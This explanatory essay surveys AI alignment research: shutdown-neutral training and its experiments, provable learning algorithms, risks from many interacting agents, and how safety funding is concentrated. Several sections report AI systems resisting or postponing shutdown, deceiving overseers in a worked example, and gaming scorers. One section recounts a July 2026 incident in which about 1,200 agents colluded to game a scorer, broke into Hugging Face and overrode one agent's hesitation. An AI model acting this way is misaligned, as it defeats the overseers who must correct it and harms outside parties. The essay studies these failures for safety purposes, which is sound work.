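Suppose an assistant will run for either one hour or five, with a 50% chance of each if it leaves its off switch alone. Its work will then be worth 10 after one hour or 20 after five. Deceiving its overseers would raise the chance of the longer run to 90%, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9 or 19. An agent that maximizes expected value compares 15 with 18 and deceives them. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the unweighted sums, 10 + 20 = 30 and 9 + 19 = 28, and leaves the switch alone. It would do the same if its work were making paperclips that nobody wanted. Thornley therefore presents POST as a further line of defense, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

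### A reward for being unpredictable

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always take the best-rewarded action, so it has to change if it is to teach random choice. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function designed for this. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. A button in the grid delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and earns less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply take turns between lengths. For collecting a coin, it earns

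λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid in which the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button and reach a coin worth 4 in a long run. In the first run both choices earn 1, because 2/2 equals 4/4 and the exponent on 0.9 is 0. In the second run, repeating the first length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, and switching earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.054. An agent that always chooses the long run earns about 1.949 over the two runs. An agent that chooses each length with equal probability earns 1 plus the average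 of 0.949 and 1.054, or about 2.001.

Equal chances are best here because they make a repeat least likely. If the agent picks the long run with probability p, the two lengths match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest when p is one half. The difference grows with the number of runs. Over 32 runs, always choosing the long run would earn about 16, and choosing at random would earn about 33. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of runs chooses evenly among the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

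The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 bits if the agent always picks the same one and 1 bit if it picks each half the time. In the main grid, agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 and ordinary agents 0.20. Usefulness, the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collected, was only slightly lower with the new reward, at 0.90 compared with 0.94 for ordinary agents.

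The method needs an estimate of m, which designers of a real agent would not know exactly. When the researchers left out m and varied the value of one length's coin from a tenth to ten times the value of the other's, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the agent chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time.

### From grids to language models

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on 200 others. With two standard training algorithms, the networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were also 11% and 18% more useful than ordinary agents on the new grids, perhaps because random choice kept them from memorizing the training grids.

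In a later post, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, the team reports training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice problems with short and long options. They tested the models on new kinds of task and on a type of problem missing from training, in which a model could raise its chance of running longer by accepting a lower score at every length. As in the example of the assistant, this trade always raised the expected score, so an ordinary maximizer would make it.

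| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the long option | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The second row matters most for safety. Training roughly halved the chance that a model would pay to influence its shutdown, on a kind of problem it had not practiced. This is evidence for the theory, which predicts that learning POST on simple choices will carry over to uncertain ones. But Neutrality+ requires the chance to be zero, and it was still above 20% for both models. The last row looks much better, but it applies only if a model always takes its most likely option. A model run that way could not choose at random between lengths, which POST requires.

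Control problems showed that the two models had learned somewhat different things. Qwen mostly followed the theory. It became nearly indifferent to influencing shutdown when doing so did not change the score, and favored it when doing so improved the score at every length. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even then. This general reluctance might be safer than Neutrality+, but it is not the property in the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to last.

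An earlier version of the experiment told a smaller Llama model explicitly that it could influence a human overseer. Training reduced how often the model did so from 91% to 47%.

### What has to generalize

The proposal depends on training in several places. An agent that has learned to choose at random in grids and short problems must keep doing so when the choices are unfamiliar and there are thousands of possible lengths. It must then conclude from this lack of preference that it should not interfere with its shutdown.

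Thornley and colleagues support the second step with a comparison. An agent that chose lengths at random but spent resources to change their probabilities would be like someone who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect the rest of an advanced agent's training to remove such wasteful behavior. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what ordinary training does to a capable agent, and they call their argument for it somewhat speculative.

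They also assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more. If disabling a monitor made a task easier, an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ might disable it, much as Qwen influenced shutdown when that improved its score at every length. POST also does not rule out creating other agents. In the discussion under the post, a defender of the proposal conceded this but replied that exact copies would be neutral too and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

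Traders can lead some agents with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps that ends with the agents paying for something they could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Developers would have to train it to do that as well.

The proposal would avoid some failures of mainstream training. RLHF goes wrong when people reward the wrong thing, but a program can measure the length of a run exactly. Thornley also argues that POST is simpler than human values and so easier for a network to learn. The proposal would help much less against a model that deceived its developers from early in training, because such a model could choose at random until training ended and then stop doing so.

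### Is the safety worth the cost?

Thorstad doubts that a neutral agent is useful. In his version of the grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more steps and makes a second coin reachable. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps gave access to a thousand coins. The usefulness score misses this loss because it compares the agent only with others whose runs were the same length.

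Thornley responds that real agents face uncertainty, and that under uncertainty they would follow Neutrality+ and do the task instead of tossing coins. The two arguments apply to different situations, and experiments have not yet settled which is closer to real work. The team plans to measure how well neutral agents perform when nobody adjusts the score for length. A neutral agent would have no reason to spend resources to avoid its own destruction, if that counts as the end of its run. This might hardly matter for an office assistant but could be expensive for a robot on Mars.

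Thorstad also thinks the First Theorem overlooks how agents ordinarily respond to requests. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that people may have seen a danger, and an agent that cares at all about their wishes would take this into account. He argues that to show agents will resist even when a catastrophe is at stake, Thornley would have to assume they care very little about people, which is a much stronger claim than that they will not always do what people want. Mainstream training might make agents care enough to stop in such cases without help from theory.

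Current models give his view some support. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and ran 63,000 tests of how seven models responded. None of the models had his training. When the models could check that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another set of computer tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a scheduled shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

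Noncompliance was much higher without the check, rising from zero to 23% on the computer tasks for Anthropic's Fable 5. The models that obeyed most readily were also the easiest to fool. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Fable 5 stopped for one.

These results do not show how the models would behave if they had strong goals and a way to disable the switch. They also concern whether a model obeys a message, which POST would not teach by itself. POST would keep an agent from interfering with the switch. If a model ignores a message, operators can still stop it by ending its process. Training for obedience and training for neutrality could therefore complement each other, though both rely on reinforcement learning.

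### A learning algorithm with a proof

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy would change the learning algorithm itself, so that safety would not depend on a network learning the right lesson. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical account of agents that learn, and algorithms whose behavior people can prove in advance.

Many such proofs concern regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best strategy would have earned. Suppose a proof shows that an agent's regret after n decisions is at most 10√n points. After 100 decisions it may have lost up to 100 points, or one per decision. After 10,000 it may have lost up to 1,000, or a tenth of a point per decision, so it must be learning. Because the bound is proved for the algorithm, nobody has to infer it from a sample of the agent's behavior.

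Proofs of this kind usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption is dangerous for a powerful AI, which might do something irreversible while still learning. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound without it by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid disaster. The proof covers agents with a finite number of possible situations, actions and theories about the world. Another difficulty is that the real world is more complicated than any theory an agent could hold, partly because the world contains the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses this by having the agent consider sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst case in each set.

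If the agenda succeeded, it would avoid the assumptions that weaken Thornley's proposal, namely that a network has generalized correctly and that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. But an algorithm with a proof also has to be useful enough for someone to choose it over a language model, and Kosoy's has not come close to this. Neural networks learn very well for reasons that existing theory only partly explains. If she used one inside her algorithm to make it more capable, the proof would have to assume that the network had learned its part properly, and engineers would check that assumption by testing the network.

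The guarantee also depends on the adviser and the goal. If the adviser can't recognize a disaster in an area where the AI knows more than people do, asking for advice may not make the agent any safer. And a small regret is desirable only if the points measure what people want, and ensuring that they do is the specification problem.

### Knowing what to look for

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests a use for theory that involves no new training. The wider idea behind it, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that very different minds learning about the same world will settle on many of the same concepts. If human concepts such as "tree" or "person" meet the theorem's conditions, researchers would know in advance that a capable model must contain equivalent information somewhere, and could look for it. This could replace some of the guessing interpretability researchers now do about which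 concepts a network uses.

The theorem applies to two minds that make the same predictions, so using it here relies on the mainstream assumption that training has made the model's predictions match those of the people studying it. A network trained on human writing might come close to this on everyday matters, so the theorem is most useful where the model and those people already agree. A superhuman model would predict some things much better than people, and people most need to understand its plans in those areas. The theorem in this form does not guarantee a translation where their predictions differ.

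Researchers may also be unable to find a translation that exists. Even if the coin's kind is some function of a model's latents, they would still need an interpretability tool they could trust to learn which function it is and which of the network's activations carry those latents. They would also have to show that the concepts that matter for safety meet the conditions. Temperature probably meets them, because any part of a room is enough to estimate it, but it is far less clear that "deception" does.

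### Ruling plans out

Theory can also be useful without anyone building on it, because it can show developers that a plan won't work before they train an agent. Thornley and colleagues review several earlier ideas for making agents accept shutdown. One is to adjust an agent's goals so that it always values shutting down and staying on equally. Soares and colleagues found that such an agent would act as though shutdown were impossible, and so would have no reason to keep its off switch working. An agent whose goal is to shut down might misbehave on purpose so that people would turn it off.

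Experiments have sometimes confirmed predictions from such reasoning. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms, including Q-learning, do not reward an agent for avoiding interruption. Jan Leike and colleagues later trained two standard agents in a small grid with an off switch. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed the shutdown, but A2C, which learns in a different way, resisted it. The usual methods for fine-tuning language models are closer to A2C, so the 2016 result does not cover them.

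Using theory to rule out plans depends least on mainstream methods, but it still depends on them somewhat, because a theorem rules out a plan only for agents that satisfy its conditions. Thorstad gives an example from Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who studied what an agent would do in a situation it had never met in training. For any set of goals that would lead the agent to shut down there, swapping the value of shutting down with the value of another state that the agent could keep returning to gives a set of goals that leads it to avoid shutdown. Both sets fit the training equally well. If there are nine such states, at most about one in ten of the possible sets of goals favors shutdown.

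The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion that agents will probably avoid shutdown also requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goals that fit the data. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, because networks learn general features of situations that carry over to new cases. He may be wrong about how far this goes, but only experiments on trained networks can settle that.

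### The Alignment Research Center's backup plan

The Alignment Research Center runs the best-known theoretical programme outside this tradition. Its leader, Paul Christiano, helped invent RLHF and was until this year head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Rob Wiblin, introducing a series of Christiano's lectures, described the center's work as a "theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods completely fail. In the lectures, Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

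The center has published research on estimating a network's behavior from its weights, including behavior too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold for about one input in a million, and testers who tried 100,000 inputs would have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Someone who could work out the two rates from the weights could multiply them to estimate how often the failure occurs, without finding an example. But if a single feature of the input sets off both conditions, the failure occurs on one input in 1,000, so the method has to detect such connections.

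This programme would keep mainstream training, since it studies the networks that training produces, but it would replace mainstream testing. Even a model that recognized every test could not distort an estimate made from its weights, although someone would still have to define "dangerous" precisely enough to use in the calculation.

### Does theory have to be usable now?

Defenders of agent foundations can reply that these objections weaken the case for theory's practical use but not for its independence, since a proof would be no less likely if RLHF stopped working. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before engineers used them for encryption. AI may also speed up the work. Christiano expects it to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

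The reply is right about finding the theory but leaves out building the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theorists have a 20% chance of finding a sound design, and that developers would then have a 50% chance of building it with ordinary training. The agenda's overall chance of success is 10%. If mainstream training turned out to be untrustworthy, theorists would be just as likely to find the design, but the chance of building it might fall to 10%, and the agenda's chance of success to 2%.

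If ordinary training methods failed, the effect on agent foundations would depend on the cause. If developers had been rewarding the wrong behavior, Thornley's method might still work, because the length of a run is easy to reward correctly. If models had learned to fake good behavior during training, his method would probably fail too. Kosoy's would still work, provided her algorithms had become capable enough to use. The center's estimates could still work in both cases, since they would not depend on the model's cooperation.

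Time is a harder problem, because a backup has to be ready when the main plan fails. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within the next year. AI help would speed up the proofs more than the choice of definitions, because theorists still have to judge definitions themselves, and a wrong one can look right for years. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now to give security and governance time to catch up. The delay would also make his backup plan more likely to be ready.

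## Do the agendas all study one misaligned model at a time?

Thornley wants an agent that leaves its off switch alone, Kosoy wants a learning algorithm with a proof, and Christiano's center wants to predict a network's behavior from its weights. All of them study one AI system at a time, as do most researchers who test chatbots, read activations or design predictors. Critics think this leaves out a large part of the danger. Companies now run thousands of AI agents at once, and serious harm could come from how those agents affect one another, or from institutions that gradually stop needing people, even if every system did what its user asked. Every agenda could then reach its goal without making people safe.

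### Two assistants that serve their users

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask their own AI assistant to book the earliest possible appointment at the same busy clinic. An assistant can send one request or hundreds. Sending hundreds gets a user ahead of someone whose assistant sends one, but if both assistants send hundreds, the booking system slows down and everyone waits. The table gives each user's satisfaction in invented points.

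| | Ben's assistant sends one | Ben's assistant sends hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant sends one** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's assistant sends hundreds** | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

When Ben's assistant sends one request, Ana gets 4 points if hers sends hundreds and 3 if it sends one. When Ben's sends hundreds, she gets 2 points if hers does too and 1 if it sends one. Her assistant therefore serves her best by sending hundreds whatever Ben's does, and Ben's assistant faces the same choice. Both users end up with 2 points when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither assistant lied or disobeyed, and each would pass a test of whether it serves its user.

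Developers could change what the assistants care about. Sending hundreds of requests instead of one gains an assistant's own user 1 point and costs the other user 2, so an assistant would send one request if it weighted the other user's points more than half as much as its own user's. But if only Ana's assistant is this considerate, she gets 1 point and Ben gets 4. Ana may then switch to a less considerate product, so the company that sold her the first one could lose customers by making its assistant considerate.

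Repeated dealings can also solve the problem. Suppose each assistant sends one request until the other sends hundreds, and from then on sends hundreds itself. If δ is the chance that they will meet again after each round, restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each user on average, while sending hundreds first is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is one half or more. The clinic could also solve the problem by accepting only one request per patient, without any change to either model.

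### Groups, markets and institutions

Three works from 2025 develop the criticism in different directions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and many colleagues sort the ways groups of AI systems can fail into three kinds. Ana's and Ben's assistants are an example of conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but their actions don't fit together, as when two self-driving cars follow different conventions about who gives way. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The truce between the two assistants is welcome at a clinic, but the same strategy would let two shops' pricing agents keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely, such as when agents can't make credible promises or when a group acquires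 abilities or goals that none of its members has. Their main addition is to locate the fault in the relations between agents, which a test of one agent would not examine.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence could first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another, rather than as the one very capable model researchers usually picture. The network could do things that none of its agents can, so developers who tested each agent for dangerous abilities might find none. The paper proposes keeping such agents inside controlled markets, with limited connections to the rest of the economy, records of what agents do, and reputations that agents can lose. This goes further than Hammond's list because the system that needs aligning may not be a model and may not belong to any single company.

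*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want, and the ordinary means of correcting it, such as strikes and votes, may become less effective. Changes in one institution also weaken the others, since firms that need fewer people can still spend money on politics. None of this requires AI agents to interact in any unusual way, and each step could be a sensible decision by a manager whose AI systems obey perfectly.

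Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment. One obvious weakness is that people with loyal AI advisers might see the danger coming and pass laws to protect their share of power and income. Whether they would do so in time depends on politics, and we can learn little about that from research on a single model. Nora Ammann of ARIA co-wrote the paper, so at least one leader of the four alternatives takes this danger seriously.

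### Counting the agendas

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives the same impression as the critics. Its web page *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* describes traditional work on safe general AI as focused on idealized decision theory and individual agents. This impression can be checked against the review's own catalogue, which has 74 entries with short descriptions, not counting the lists of what each company published.

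This count uses only those descriptions. An entry counts as "society" if its description presents institutions, communities or another human collective as the thing to align or as the standard an AI has to fit. It counts as "several systems" if its problem arises only when AI systems interact with one another. Every other entry counts as "one model", including agendas such as debate, which use a second model only as a tool for getting safe work out of the first.

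| Object of study | Agendas | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 68 (92%) | 710 (92%) |
| Several systems | 2 (3%) | 24 (3%) |
| Society | 4 (5%) | 38 (5%) |

The two entries on several systems cover theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs. Of the four on society, one treats AI-assisted institutions and economic systems as things that can themselves be misaligned. The other three ask whose values, or which civic rules and practices, an AI should follow. Those three arguably still concern what one model should value, and including them would raise the "one model" count to 71. Reading the other categories as generously as possible would instead lower it to 62, by moving out five agendas that use one model to supervise, improve or explain another, and one that studies how public stories about AI shape the models trained on them. Between 84% and 96% of the agendas therefore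 study one model, depending on how these cases are classified.

The difference in staff may be even larger. The editors estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models through their outputs, the core of mainstream alignment. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context* lists 5 for that agenda, which aims to fit AI to the roles people already have in good institutions.

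The editors deliberately leave out policy, resilience and indirect risks, so their catalogue was bound to contain little about society. They also spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader from AE Studio complained that three titles listed under AE Studio's approach did not match any real work. A few wrong titles would hardly change the proportions, but the omission of policy work matters because the count describes only the technical field known as AI safety, and other people study institutions under other names.

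Only a partial count of this kind is possible for Britain's Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two goals, preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and designing systems that do not attempt them. These goals fit a model with harmful aims but fit Ana's and Ben's assistants badly, since neither attempted anything dangerous. However, the fund also invites economists to study AI agents in strategic settings, so applicants could work on groups of agents.

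The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first 60 projects. LawZero's Scientist AI and a Stanford project to make the results of training more predictable each concern one system. The third, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, aims among other things to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems, so it counts as research on society, though its models begin with one AI and its users.

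Recipients have described five more projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers one on how training can produce a misaligned system and another on the data needed to learn people's honest preferences. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organization, describes Linglong Kong's project on fine-tuning against misaligned behavior and Zhijing Jin's, which uses game theory to seek guarantees when several agents work together. A title in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), refers to misalignment and trust in human–AI interactions, which counts as one model under the rule.

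Six of the eight projects study one model, one studies several systems and one studies society. These eight were selected for publicity from 60, so we can't infer the proportions of the whole fund from them, but they show that the fund pays for some work that looks beyond a single model.

UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate programme of 20 projects on systemic safety, meant to help financial markets, healthcare and energy grids withstand AI-related failures. One theme is how competition or collusion might emerge among AI agents in games when no designer intended it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds work on groups of agents, such as a Harvard project on how one agent can commit itself to a strategy that leads others to cooperate. Researchers are therefore working on the neglected problems, but a funder who chooses from a list of "alignment agendas" may never see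 their proposals.

### What the agents did in July 2026

Until recently most of this was theory and small games. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report spending six days at OpenAI and receiving over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact private information.

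On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve an answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

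An agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them on tasks they could not solve. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained each answer. Some hoped to learn more about the scorer from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face, and that search led to the attack, in which about 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined quickly.

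The agents divided the work among themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the board, as its computing budget ran down, handed its accumulated work to a newer agent with more resources. The newer agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Other agents passed its assignments further down, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received one that traced back to it. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD and STOP to protect shared equipment, but these sometimes failed and the agents quarreled.

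The coordinator even assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way. All of this effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, and many agents already had the correct one.

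OpenAI did not understand what was happening until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages during training, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was.

### One fault copied many times, or a fault of the group?

On one reading, this was a failure of the group, and no test of a single model would have been designed to find it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They did so partly because some agents ran experiments that were bad for themselves. The investigators did not expect this either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them describes considering more ordinary explanations, such as an evaluation set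 up for several agents, before learning that 1,200 separate agents had formed large teams.

The other reading is that one badly trained model behaved badly in many places at once. OpenAI traces the incident mainly to one internal research model, although copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Cheating by probing the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, as did unauthorized messages between agents. Copies of a model share the same weights and so the same faults, which makes 700 copies joining an attack closer to one decision repeated 700 times than to 700 independent decisions. Many of the agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, which an aligned model would not have done.

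The two readings are compatible, because a flaw in one model can go unnoticed until many copies run together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, and any agent that finds one has a 90% chance of joining in. Testers who ran the model alone 1,000 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an agent start a board, and no other agent would be there to reply. If 20,000 agents ran together, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one started a board, and most of the agents that found it would join.

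OpenAI's list of the contributing patterns supports this mixed view. Two of them, reward hacking and persistence on impossible tasks, would appear in an agent working alone. The other two, unauthorized communication and adopting goals from other agents, require more than one agent. In one case an agent hesitated, reasoning that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote GO and gave it six minutes. Testers evaluating the first agent alone might have counted its hesitation as good behavior.

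Developers could test for this with a single model by placing one copy in a sandbox with a message board full of fake messages from colleagues and seeing whether it joins them. If more than 90% of real agents joined, this test would probably have revealed the problem. But someone would have had to think of it, and developers could not use it to predict what a thousand cooperating agents would achieve. Like other behavioral tests, it would also be vulnerable to evaluation awareness.

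The incident is weaker evidence for the broader claim that well-behaved systems can cause a disaster together. Every agent that joined the attack was doing something OpenAI had not authorized, whereas Ana's and Ben's assistants did nothing wrong by their users' standards. The incident also doesn't bear on gradual disempowerment, which would take years and need no break-in. It is a case of collusion, one of the seven failure modes in Dung and Mai's table, but on a scale the table does not cover.

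The alternatives to mainstream methods would have helped unevenly. An interpretability tool might have detected an agent's intention to cheat, but the agents often wrote this down anyway. The problem was that nobody had connected what hundreds of them were writing. Thornley's proposal to make agents neutral about shutdown would not have stopped an agent from passing its project on before its budget ran out, as the founder of the board did. A verified sandbox would have been the best protection, since a proof that nothing gets out holds for 1,200 agents as well as for one. But its specification would have had to forbid messages between agents as well as internet access, and a designer who pictured one dangerous model might have left out the rule about messages.

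### Does aligning one model come first?

Most alignment researchers could reply that a single model is the right place to start. Rules for a group of AI systems work only if its members follow them or somebody can enforce them. If the agents in July had been aligned, each would have refused to join, and one that told OpenAI's staff about the board could have ended the affair within hours. A sufficiently capable misaligned model might also do all the damage by itself. And trustworthy AI could help people work out better rules for markets and institutions, which they can't safely do with AI they don't trust.

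Work on groups also depends on the single-model agendas, at least as much as those agendas depend on one another. A proof that a set of incentives will keep agents honest relies on assumptions about what the agents want. The agents in July were trying to satisfy a scoring rule that did not exist. A designer who assumed they would act to raise their real scores would have predicted that those with the right answer would stop, but many carried on for days. Until single-model research can determine what a model is pursuing, researchers may build their game theory on the wrong goals.

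The reply is persuasive about what matters most, but it doesn't show that the rest can wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 50% chance of learning to align individual systems, and that if they do, there is an 80% chance that many such systems together won't cause a disaster. The overall chance that things go well is then 40%. Raising the 50% by ten points brings the overall chance to 48%, while raising the 80% by ten points brings it only to 45%, so if the two improvements take equal effort, work on single models should come first.

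A point of improvement in aligning single systems probably doesn't cost the same as a point in keeping groups of them safe. One more researcher may make much more difference to an agenda with 5 people than to one with over 500. If the same money would buy one point of improvement on single systems or three on groups, the overall chance would rise by 0.8 points in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Some of the work on groups can also start before anyone has solved the harder problem of aligning single systems. Developers can already run today's models together in a sealed environment and observe them, and a clinic can already limit its bookings.

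In this example, the single-model agendas together can't raise the chance that things go well above 80%, even if interpretability, verification, agent foundations and non-agentic designs each become certain to produce an aligned system.

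## How many separate judgements decide which agendas are funded?

Agendas that share no methods can still fail together if the same few people choose what to fund, because an idea those people overlook may never get any staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

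### Who pays for what

AI companies decide what their own alignment teams do, so their researchers need a manager's approval rather than a grant. Managers judge research separately from grantmakers, but they tend to favor work that helps with the company's current models. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, now concentrates on work likely to be useful within 18 months.

Outside the companies, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the table below. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff member lukeprog (2026) expects it to direct about $1 billion from its main partner, Good Ventures, to AI work in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the 2025 total at $34.9 million. The Alignment Project, run by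 Britain's AI Security Institute, has grown to £27 million for some 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

| Funder | Latest sum | What it backs | Several agendas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1bn expected in 2026 | AI safety and policy, including interpretability and theory | yes |
| Canada and Germany | C$300m | LawZero's non-agentic AI | no |
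| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | formal verification | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9m in 2025 | agent foundations, model testing, policy, biosecurity | yes |
| Alignment Project | £27m | about 60 projects, including Scientist AI | yes |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show how much each agenda receives. Coefficient Giving's figure covers one year and includes policy work, while ARIA's covers a programme lasting several years. The Long-Term Future Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, also pay for AI safety work.

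A funder that backs several agendas can shape all of them before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research, *Request for Proposals*, covered both "model transparency" and "trust from first principles". In a guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred its favorites and marked others as having a high bar, which it advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid. Researchers who followed this advice adopted the funder's preferences before any reviewer read their proposals.

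Some donors back more than one fund. The AI Safety Fund, with a little over $10 million, had support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences also back the Alignment Project, as does ARIA. Dozens of other donors, some with billions to give, take advice from Coefficient Giving. There are therefore many more donors than people choosing what to fund.

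### Three funders or one reviewer

Suppose any one reviewer would reject a sound but unusual proposal 70% of the time (an invented figure), and its author applies to three funders. If each funder has its own reviewer and the reviewers judge independently, all three funders reject it 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. If two of the funders share a reviewer, the figure is 49%. If all three share one, it is 70%, and the second and third applications add nothing. The author would need seven independent reviewers to bring the chance of rejection by every funder below 10%.

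Separate reviewers also approve more bad proposals. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves an unsound proposal 10% of the time, and funders receive 100 unsound proposals along with 10 that are sound but unusual. On average, a single shared reviewer approves 10 of the unsound proposals and 3 of the sound ones. With three separate reviewers, at least one approves 27 of the unsound proposals and 6 or 7 of the sound ones. Funding each additional sound proposal takes nearly six more grants. That is worth the money if the grants are small and one good agenda could matter a great deal, but it would be hard to justify if every grant were large enough to found an organization.

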